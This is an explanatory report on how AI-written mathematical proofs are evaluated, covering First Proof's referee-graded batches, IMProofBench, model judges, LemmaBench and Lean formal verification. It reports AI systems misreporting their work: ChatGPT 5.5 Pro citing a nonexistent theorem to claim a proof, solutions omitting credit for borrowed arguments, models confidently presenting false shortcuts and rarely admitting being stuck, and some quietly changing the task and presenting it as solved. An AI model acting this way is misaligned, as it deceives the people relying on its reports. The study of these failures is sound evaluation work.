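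One question concerns a way of combining two polynomials of the same degree, which turns *x*² − 1 and *x*² − 4, for example, into *x*² − 5. The roots of these three polynomials are 2, 4 and 2√5 apart, and the squares of the first two distances add up to the square of the third (4 + 16 = 20). The same is true of any two quadratics that begin with *x*² and have real roots. For higher degrees, the question uses a more complicated measure of how far apart the roots are, and asks whether its value for the combined polynomial is always at least the sum of its values for the other two. A yes or no could be a guess, so the answer needs a proof.

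The answers had to be unpublished because models are now very good at searching the literature and at restating a question in another form. If a proof is already online, it is hard to tell whether a model solved the problem or found the proof. The questions were also ones that mathematicians had actually needed to answer. Nobody had to add conditions to make the answer a number, as often happens with FrontierMath problems.

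Abouzaid and colleagues did not call their set of ten questions a benchmark because they thought it was too small and they had no grading scheme. They estimated that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. Anyone could try the questions with any system, and the group asked participants to share complete transcripts.

Many people submitted solutions, but the organisers found them nearly impossible to vet, according to *Inquiry & Impact*, a publication of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They also couldn't tell how much of the work the models had done alone. Some solutions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. AI companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes the companies' efforts as opaque. For the second batch,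 the organisers therefore ran every system themselves, accepted only publicly available models and hired referees.

### From candidate problem to verdict

Contributors to the second batch needed an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote a statement in advance about how new the argument was and how long it had taken, and they agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account, that there were about 20 candidates. A human referee checked each contributor's own solution.

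In late April, the contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, through a service that did not retain the data. The organisers dropped two problems because the models had found published results that quickly led to the answers. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final selection.

Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three academic teams entered harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro but could use other GPT, Claude and Gemini models to check or improve answers. The Moonshot harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rule about public models excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos,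 as Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026).

The organisers ran each system on their own cloud account. Each system received all ten problems as files and had 24 hours to return a solution to each, with no human help. The organisers then gave the solutions animal names and sent each solution to two or three of 30 referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June.

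Referees chose between four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The important boundary was between minor and major revisions, because only the first two grades counted as a pass. If a proof contained an error or a gap, referees had to ask themselves whether they trusted an expert to fix it without showing them the correction. If so, they gave it minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below this grade, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then turned the reports into a single verdict. These are the verdicts that Abouzaid and colleagues published on 10 June, with the cost of each run:

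| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
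| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed seven of the ten problems. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, but only five were essentially flawless. ProofCouncil has no verdict on Problem 6 because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers caused the harness to stop. The editors considered a flawless grade plausible there, since ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. The Momus team reported signs of timeouts or similar faults in at least four calls, so the system's single pass is weak evidence about Gemini.

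The time contributors had spent on a problem poorly predicted how the systems would do. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, yet two systems solved it flawlessly. Problem 4 took Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 7 took a few hours, and all four systems solved it.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought that in some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea that closed the last gap in the human proof, and that in others they had the right structure but couldn't complete the details.

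### The price of a pass

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, but the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved Problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not. The referees rejected ProofCouncil's most expensive answer, a $951 attempt at Problem 4 that was presented as incomplete but contained some of the ideas in Guth's proof.

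ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to have solved the same problem in a run that cost $10. It quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, cited it as Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. The prompt may have encouraged this, because OpenAI's instructions were not to return until the model had a complete proof.

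Checking the solutions also took a lot of the referees' time. Mohammed Abouzaid, another of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the batch was how hard the solutions were to check. Some faults were easy to spot. Momus's attempt at Problem 4 included two inequalities that a referee tested by rescaling the shapes. Doubling every length multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality could be true at every size. But a referee who passed the UCLA solution to Problem 6 warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult.

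Referees are most likely to make mistakes on proofs like that one. These referees had two days, whereas a journal often takes half a year or more to review a paper. They also disagreed about some grades. They debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected, because it relied on a supposedly published fact that nobody had published. The fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. First Proof's best protection is publishing the problems, solutions and referee reports, so other mathematicians can look for errors that the referees missed.

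### Problem 2: a borrowed argument

A Möbius band is a strip of paper whose ends are joined after a half twist. If the strip is too short for its width, the ends won't meet. Richard Schwartz proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. His proof, published in a journal in 2025, settled a conjecture from 1977. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands with any ratio above √3, so his bound is the best possible.

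For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles. Each triangle has one side on the edge of the strip, and the surface must shorten that side and lengthen the other two. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. His published theorem doesn't apply because it is about paper, which can't stretch or shrink. A system had to find its own proof or recognise that his published proof was relevant and adapt it. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could do this fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years.

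Three systems adapted Schwartz's paper. His argument finds two line segments across the strip that lie at right angles in a single plane without crossing, like the strokes of a T. It then uses their lengths to prove a minimum length for the strip. ProofCouncil followed this part line by line in places. It kept Schwartz's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the other half of the proof, which shows that ratios just above √3 are possible. One referee was evidently Schwartz himself, since he called it "pretty shocking" that a solution had left out his paper.

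All three solutions passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was correct. Momus openly relied on Schwartz's theorem but applied it to surfaces that stretch, so the referees rejected its solution.

Adapting a proof to a new setting is ordinary mathematical work, and models that do it well are useful. ProofCouncil also added its own construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees. But the grade of minor revisions is a poor measure of how usable its solution was. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately for not crediting Schwartz. A mathematician who didn't know Schwartz's paper could have published its argument as new. The missing reference also made checking harder, because the quickest way to check an adapted proof is to compare it with the original.

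Referees found missing, wrong or invented references in nine of the ten solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and six of the nine from ProofCouncil, even though ProofCouncil was supposed to check its citations.

### Problem 5: a new route

Problem 5 had no such example to copy. It concerns a curve with fixed ends that smooths out as heat does, while random noise disturbs it at every point. An upward push also acts on the curve, but only where its height is exactly zero. The question is whether there is at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over shapes that stays the same as the curve evolves.

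The usual methods work only when the push is less abrupt. According to an earlier paper on the equation, one standard property that would have helped settle the question seemed out of reach. The three contributors avoided the need for this property by studying what happens as time goes to infinity. The work took four to five weeks and required some specialists in long-run behaviour and others in the necessary estimates.

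ProofCouncil took a different route, and uniqueness follows from its first two steps:

1. It used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool that combines estimates over short time intervals, to show that the total effect of the push is small enough to control.
2. It then used Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added force. Any set of shapes that has probability zero in the long run without the push also has probability zero at each later time with it.

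The second step is stronger than the corresponding step in the human proof because it holds after any finite time. The solution cost $313, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

The proof was new, but it used tools from the literature, and the referees wanted a citation for the sewing lemma. The achievement was recognizing that these tools would work where specialists had expected them to fail.

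ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its answer to Problem 5, which cost $11, as a complete proof. At the crucial step, it applied a published result to every starting curve, when the result holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero, but dealing with them is the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. The UCLA harness and Momus did not prove uniqueness either, but both marked the gap in their answers, which would have saved a mathematician some time.

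### Separate marks in the third batch

In October 2026, referees gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a proof like ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 could now score well on correctness and badly on attribution. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that the scale ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution passed if its average mark for correctness was at least 0.5. Wrong answers received negative marks and blanks received zero.

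Negative marks give a system a reason to leave a problem blank. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.4 on average by answering, so it should submit nothing. The number of passes, which made the headlines, does not distinguish a blank from a wrong proof, since neither counts as a pass.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five systems 24 hours for ten new problems, whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long. One system was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt, and another was Siege, a harness from Anthropic that used Claude Opus 5.5. The other three were also harnesses. ProofCouncil this time used GPT-6 Astra and several other models, MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

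First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra had solved seven for $36. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The other two systems solved four and three problems. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

MerLean therefore passed at most four problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone passed seven, so a harness can evidently make a model's results worse. Siege left five problems blank and passed three or four of the five it answered, a success rate of 60% or 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and passed 70%. The sample is too small to show whether Siege's answers were more reliable, but a mathematician using Siege would have had only one or two failed proofs to read instead of three.

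Citations improved but were still unreliable. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Exposition was weak even in the best system, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average mark for it. Terence Tao's worry that proofs will arrive faster than people can absorb them applies even to a system that is right nine times out of ten.

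First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks. Referees found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a gap of at least ten months. This is good evidence about Humanize, but weaker evidence about Kimi K3, since MerLean's result shows how much a harness can matter, and weaker still about open-weight models in general. The organisers plan to test the two kinds of system separately in January 2027.

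### Did the systems improve?

First Proof also says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. For the OpenAI model, this matches the published verdicts, which give ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five passes and GPT-6 Astra seven. But ProofCouncil passed six problems in June, so it gained three. A gain of two would require a June score of seven, so the organisers probably gave it credit for Problem 6, which it lost to the server errors. Scientific American also put the June score at "six or seven", but attributed the range to answers on the edge between minor and major revisions.

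Both comparisons are uncertain because the two batches used different problems and different pass rules. The maximum length of the human proofs also rose from 8 to 12 pages, which may have made the later problems harder. Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey against pooling the two batches.

The preliminary tests in April also lowered the second batch's scores, because the final ten problems were ones that several models had already failed, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 less powerful than the Pro version that took part. The effect was probably modest, since the tests removed only two problems. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved both, it would have scored 7 out of 12, or 58%, instead of 50%. The contributors' own choices may have mattered more. They looked for problems that needed an unusual idea, had a short proof and could be stated on their own, and most questions in a mathematician's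 notebook don't fit that description.

### How much ten problems can show

Suppose that the ten problems were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones. A system's score would then be an estimate of the share of the whole collection that it could solve. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that share:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

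Here *n* is the number of problems, *p* is the fraction solved and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-6 Astra, *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.7, so the interval is (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 40% to 89%. The other scores are just as imprecise.

| Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |

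The OpenAI model's rise from five passes to seven could easily be due to chance. Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two such scores, gives a range for the change from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 53. The evidence that models improved between June and October comes mainly from other sources, such as FrontierMath.

Systems in the same batch are easier to compare because they faced the same problems. Only the problems that one system solved and the other didn't can separate them. Since ProofCouncil missed one problem and GPT-6 Astra missed three, there were either two such problems, both solved by ProofCouncil, or four, of which ProofCouncil solved three. Neither result is strong evidence that ProofCouncil is better, since if the two were equally good, it would still win both of two such problems a quarter of the time. Its lead over its base model in both batches is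 a little more convincing. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Humanize is stronger evidence, because GPT-6 Astra solved all seven of the problems that only one of the two solved. If they were equally good, one or the other would win all seven about once in 64 times.

More problems would help, but referees are scarce. Measuring a 70% success rate to within five points would take about 320 problems and, at First Proof's three referees per problem, nearly a thousand referees. Each system also had only one attempt. Models' results often vary between attempts, as they did on the Leipzig questions, so a second run on the same problems could have produced different scores.

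Anyone can now try the published problems again, though the results are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz, their own harness, on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems, including metric geometry. But a language model judged these proofs, one pass was for a partial result, and the human solutions had been public since June. Jiang and colleagues note that such results differ from expert validation.

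### IMProofBench: proofs and answers side by side

The group behind ProofCouncil also runs a larger benchmark, which Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) describe in *IMProofBench*. Its current version has 77 private problems, ranging from difficult oral-exam questions to 23 problems that their authors consider open. Each problem asks for a proof, which a mathematician grades, and many also have follow-up questions whose answers a program checks.

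One problem is to find a closed formula for the number of stable graphs with three edges. Stable graphs are a kind of network used in algebraic geometry, and each has a whole number called its genus, *g*. The pattern is simpler for graphs with one edge. There are 1 + *g*/2 of them, with *g*/2 rounded down, so there are two for *g* = 3 and five for *g* = 8. The follow-up questions are to count the three-edge graphs when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000. A model that finds a formula with a long sum in it can answer all of these by computer, but the main question requires a closed formula. One such response got two marks out of three.

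The author of each problem grades the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete), without knowing which model wrote them. Models can search the web and use mathematical software. Unlike in First Proof's second batch, the organisers select problems without considering models' performance, so the scores are less likely to be artificially low.

GPT-5.4 did best, with complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the 62 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each proved 32%. A statistical model filled in some missing grades. The standard error is about seven points, so the difference between the top two models means very little. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on follow-up questions.

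The 26-point difference between the answer and proof scores is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The answer score comes from only 40 of the problems. The 49% proof score also excludes every proof with a gap, even if it contained most of the solution. GPT-5.4 made no progress on 9% of the problems, so about 42% of its attempts made some progress without giving a complete proof.

Across individual attempts, the correlation between final-answer marks and proof grades was 0.51, which means that the answers account for about a quarter of the variation in proof grades (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Schmitt and colleagues consider final answers a useful proxy. The answers may be useful for roughly ranking models, but they don't help much in deciding whether to trust a particular proof.

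Disagreement between graders explains some of this. In a small check, two graders gave the same proof the same mark 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. Even a perfect measure of a model's understanding couldn't match such marks exactly. First Proof uses two or three referees, which reduces the effect of this disagreement, while IMProofBench uses one grader, which makes it possible to cover more problems.

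Graders also recorded whether a response contained insights that could help an expert. They found such insights in about two thirds of GPT-5.4's attempts, which is more than the share it solved completely. For a mathematician who can repair a proof, as Marc Lackenby did with his problem on finite groups, this figure may be more relevant than the number of complete solutions.

Finding what to repair is the difficult part. Models often made only one mistake, typically an extra assumption or a false claim that made the problem much easier, and confidently presented it as a well-known result. They almost never said they were stuck, even on open problems, although the mathematicians strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing but wrong proof. Asking a second model is an unreliable check, because different models sometimes took the same false shortcut and so appeared to confirm each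 other.

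## Proofs graded by machines

First Proof needed 30 referees to grade 39 solutions in June 2026. A benchmark that tests several models on hundreds of proofs can't recruit experts at that rate, so many benchmark makers use a model judge or Lean instead. A model judge can grade a proof written in ordinary prose, but for Lean, the theorem and proof must be written in its formal language.

### How a model judge works

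A judge receives the problem, the proof and grading instructions. Some benchmark makers also supply a reference solution, so that the judge doesn't have to work out the mathematics alone. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems that experts had already marked from 0 to 7. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, and had to give a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A mark of 6 or more was a pass.

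The simplest way to compare a judge with experts is to count how often they agree, but this flatters the judge when most proofs are wrong. The experts passed 341 of the 1,000 attempts, so a judge that failed everything would agree with them 65.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, agreed with the experts on 87.3% of the attempts. If it had passed the same number of attempts at random, it would have agreed on about 55.1%. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.873 − 0.551)/(1 − 0.551), or 0.72. A judge that fails every attempt gets a kappa of 0.

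### False passes and false fails

A judge can pass a wrong proof or fail a correct one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and that a judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 15% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong proofs | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 375 | 625 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a score of 37.5% when the true figure is 30%, and 28% of the proofs it passes are wrong (105 of 375). In general, if a share *p* of the proofs is correct, and the judge passes a share *t* of the correct proofs and *f* of the wrong ones, the reported score is

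*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The same judge is much less useful on harder problems. If only 5% of the proofs are correct, it passes 18.75% of them, and 76% of those passes are wrong, compared with 4% when 80% of the proofs are correct. Gaps between models also appear smaller than they are. A true lead of 10 points appears as 10 × (*t* − *f*), or 7.5 points.

If *t* and *f* are known, the true share is (score − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), which here gives (0.375 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.30. But this works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new proofs as on the ones used to test it.

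False passes and false fails can also cancel out in the total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 340 of the olympiad attempts, one fewer than the experts did, but it passed 63 that the experts had failed and failed 64 that they had passed. About one in eight of its verdicts was therefore wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for ranking models, but a mathematician usually wants to know whether a particular proof is correct.

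Using several judges changes the balance between false passes and false fails. When Grayzel required three cheap judges to agree before passing a proof, there were 45 false passes and 76 false fails, compared with 107 and 30 under a majority vote. On a sample of 200 attempts, the best cheap judges did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost as little as $0.0016 per proof, compared with $0.162 for Opus. All of these judges had a reference solution, which a mathematician with a new proof usually doesn't have.

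Model judges make more serious errors on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs of advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 74.1%, including 38.0% of those that the experts had failed, so about one in six of its passes was wrong. If its error rates were the same on a benchmark where 10% of the proofs were correct, it would pass about 43% of the proofs, and nearly four fifths of those passes would be wrong. Llama 4 Maverick was far more lenient and passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

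The errors also varied by subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, some judges marked combinatorics proofs at least 0.30 higher than the experts did. Some marked complex analysis proofs about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalised proofs for leaving out standard steps that experts accept. A model may therefore appear strong in a field partly because its judge is lenient there.

Gonzalez and colleagues also found that judges often gave partial credit to persuasively structured proofs that human graders penalised for a false premise or a missing assumption. More detailed instructions did not help. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise the use of advanced theorems without proof hardly changed the correlation between its marks and the experts', which went from 0.69 to 0.67. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate graph theory, suggests that judges have particular trouble with subtle errors in definitions.

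### LemmaBench

*LemmaBench* uses models to prepare the problems as well as to grade the proofs. A program finds the lemmas in a new paper's source file, and a model reads everything before each lemma to collect the definitions and assumptions it needs. For example, one paper contains the lemma "If *F* is reciprocal, then *G* and *H* are even", which nobody could prove without knowing what "reciprocal" means and how *G* and *H* are defined. The completed version states that *F*(*x*) = *F*(1/*x*) for every positive *x*, that *G*(*t*) = *F*(*e*ᵗ) and that *H*(*t*) = *G*(*t*) + 1. The proof is then one line: *G*(−*t*) = *F*(1/*e*ᵗ) = *F*(*e*ᵗ) = *G*(*t*), and *H* is also even because it is *G* plus a constant.

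A judge then decides whether the lemma is self-contained. If it is, the model under test writes a proof in numbered steps, and a judge accepts or rejects that proof without seeing the paper's own.

Mathematicians checked the extraction on lemmas from one week in August 2025. Depending on the model and method, between 75.5% and 96.5% of the lemmas the judge had approved were self-contained. The figure was 90.0% for GPT-5, the developers' main extractor. Some of the other 10% may be impossible to prove as written, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

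In a second check, the developers had GPT-5 review 254 lemmas that Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted and approved. GPT-5 accepted 183, and human reviewers confirmed all of them. It rejected the other 71, but 17 of those were in fact self-contained. So 200 of the 254 lemmas, or 79%, were good, which is hard to reconcile with the 96.5% reported for the same model and method.

There is less evidence about the proof judging. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that judges had passed, and upheld 83% of GPT-5's passes, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Each percentage comes from 10 to 20 proofs. If 83% means 10 out of 12, for example, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%. The experts didn't review rejected proofs, so nobody knows how many of those were correct.

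The best scores in the three batches, by the strictest judge, were:

| Papers from | Lemmas | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

*LemmaBench* describes the rise from 10–15% to 40.8% as very fast progress. But GPT-5 was the best model in both of the first two batches, and its score more than doubled. Unless OpenAI had changed the model substantially, much of that increase probably came from the lemmas or how the developers prepared them. From February, for instance, they discarded lemmas with a citation and added an automatic filter.

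No experts have checked the judges' verdicts for the 2026 batches. The developers expect these verdicts to be at least as reliable as earlier ones. There is some support for this, because if a judge's error rates stay the same, the proofs it passes are more likely to be correct when more of the submitted proofs are correct. However, stronger models may also write wrong proofs that are harder to catch.

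The choice of judge matters more than the whole rise from February to April. These are the April scores from three judges:

| Proofs written by | GPT-5.5 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

The same GPT-5.5 proofs score from 40.8% to 65.8%, depending on which model judges them. Gemini 3.1 ranks first only when it is also the judge, and then by just four lemmas. The developers use the strictest judge for their main result, which limits how many incorrect proofs pass but may cause more correct ones to fail.

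GPT-5's February score fell from 29.6% to 15% under a stricter method, in which the judge marks each step separately and one bad step fails the whole proof. In one case, GPT-5 as judge rejected a correct proof because of a false remark, which implied that if two points are both close to a third, they are equally close to each other. In fact, two points that are each 1 cm from a third can be 2 cm apart. The proof never used the remark, and GPT-5 even described the main argument as correct in its report.

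### When almost every attempt is wrong

*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects 14,056 problems, most of them still open, from papers and open-problem lists for training models. Two open-weight models produced 220,000 attempts, and two stronger models judged a sample of 1,000 without reference solutions. An attempt counted as "correct" if its approach was sound, even if it was unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 3.7% of the sample correct, and Claude Fable 5.1 labelled 4.3%.

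False passes could account for scores this low. A judge that wrongly accepted 4% of unsound attempts would give a score of about 4% even if no attempts were sound. It is somewhat reassuring that both judges accepted the same 25 of the 994 attempts they both assessed, since random choices at their acceptance rates would overlap on only one or two. But more than half of the attempts that either judge accepted passed only one of them, and the two may share some errors.

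Son and colleagues also read 100 attempts themselves. In 25 of them, the model hadn't tried to solve the problem. In four of these, it had changed the task without saying so and presented the result as a solution. A judge without a reference solution can easily miss this.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a precise statement followed by a proof. For example, "the sum of two even integers is even" can be written and proved like this:

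```
import Mathlib

theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library. The line beginning with "theorem" states that if the integers *a* and *b* are both even, then *a* + *b* is even. The last three lines are the proof. They write *a* as *m* + *m* and *b* as *n* + *n*, then give *m* + *n* as half of the sum. The command "omega" does the remaining arithmetic. If the last line had *m* − *n* instead of *m* + *n*, Lean would report an error.

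When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. A confident tone or familiar structure doesn't affect the result, and Lean checks a 10,000-line proof as strictly as a short one. A wrong proof can get through only if someone exploits or stumbles on a software fault, of which Lean has had at least one, or adds an assumption as an axiom. Lean's manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with a separate program called comparator.

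Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, proposes four questions to ask about such proofs:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the permitted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel, an independent version of the program that checks the steps, also accept it?

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from one website, but the mistakes were in the descriptions of the theorems, where Lean could not detect them.

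### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives this plausible Lean version:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. If a benchmark asked models to prove or disprove the statement, a model could submit three zeros as a counterexample, and Lean would correctly confirm a disproof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

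*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, calls such mistakes misformalizations. Its maintainers regularly run AI systems on the problems, partly because an unexpected solution can expose a faulty statement. Sometimes the original informal problem is wrong, as with Erdős Problem 978, which was corrected as a result of several attempts to formalize it.

Erdős Problem 728 was also vague. An early Lean proof settled one reading of it, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that reading. AI later resolved the problem fully, but the proof existed only as Lean code, so *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains it in ordinary prose.

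A Lean file can also prove less than its accompanying paper. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4, not the full conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

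Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom's system used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and calls the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and no proof would exist. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because a list that is too long can still be proved complete.

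The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match its prose proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But a mathematician who wants to learn or reuse the method will read the prose proof, which Lean has not checked.

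Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose correctly. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often errors occur in ordinary papers.

### Cost, coverage and missed errors

| | Expert referees | Model judges | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for every proof | Very low | Low for checking most proofs, higher for writing them in Lean |
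| Fields covered | Any field with willing experts | Any field, but with uneven reliability | Fields whose definitions exist in Lean |
| Typical errors missed | Gaps in long or badly organised proofs | False premises and subtle errors in definitions | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

Expert grading in QEDBENCH took roughly 45 minutes per proof, while the judges in Grayzel's test cost between a fraction of a cent and 16 cents. Lean proofs vary widely in length. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that an AI harness needed about 27,000 lines of code to formalize seven theorems from two papers. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena could compile it only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

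Formally verifying an ordinary paper has become much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model.

Lean's coverage of mathematics is still uneven. In June, Lean (2026) counted more than 270,000 formalized theorems, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, still took over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Where the definitions exist, Lean can check proofs of general theorems that have no numerical answer, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses it for open problems. AI could add the missing definitions quickly, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that rushing would probably do lasting damage.

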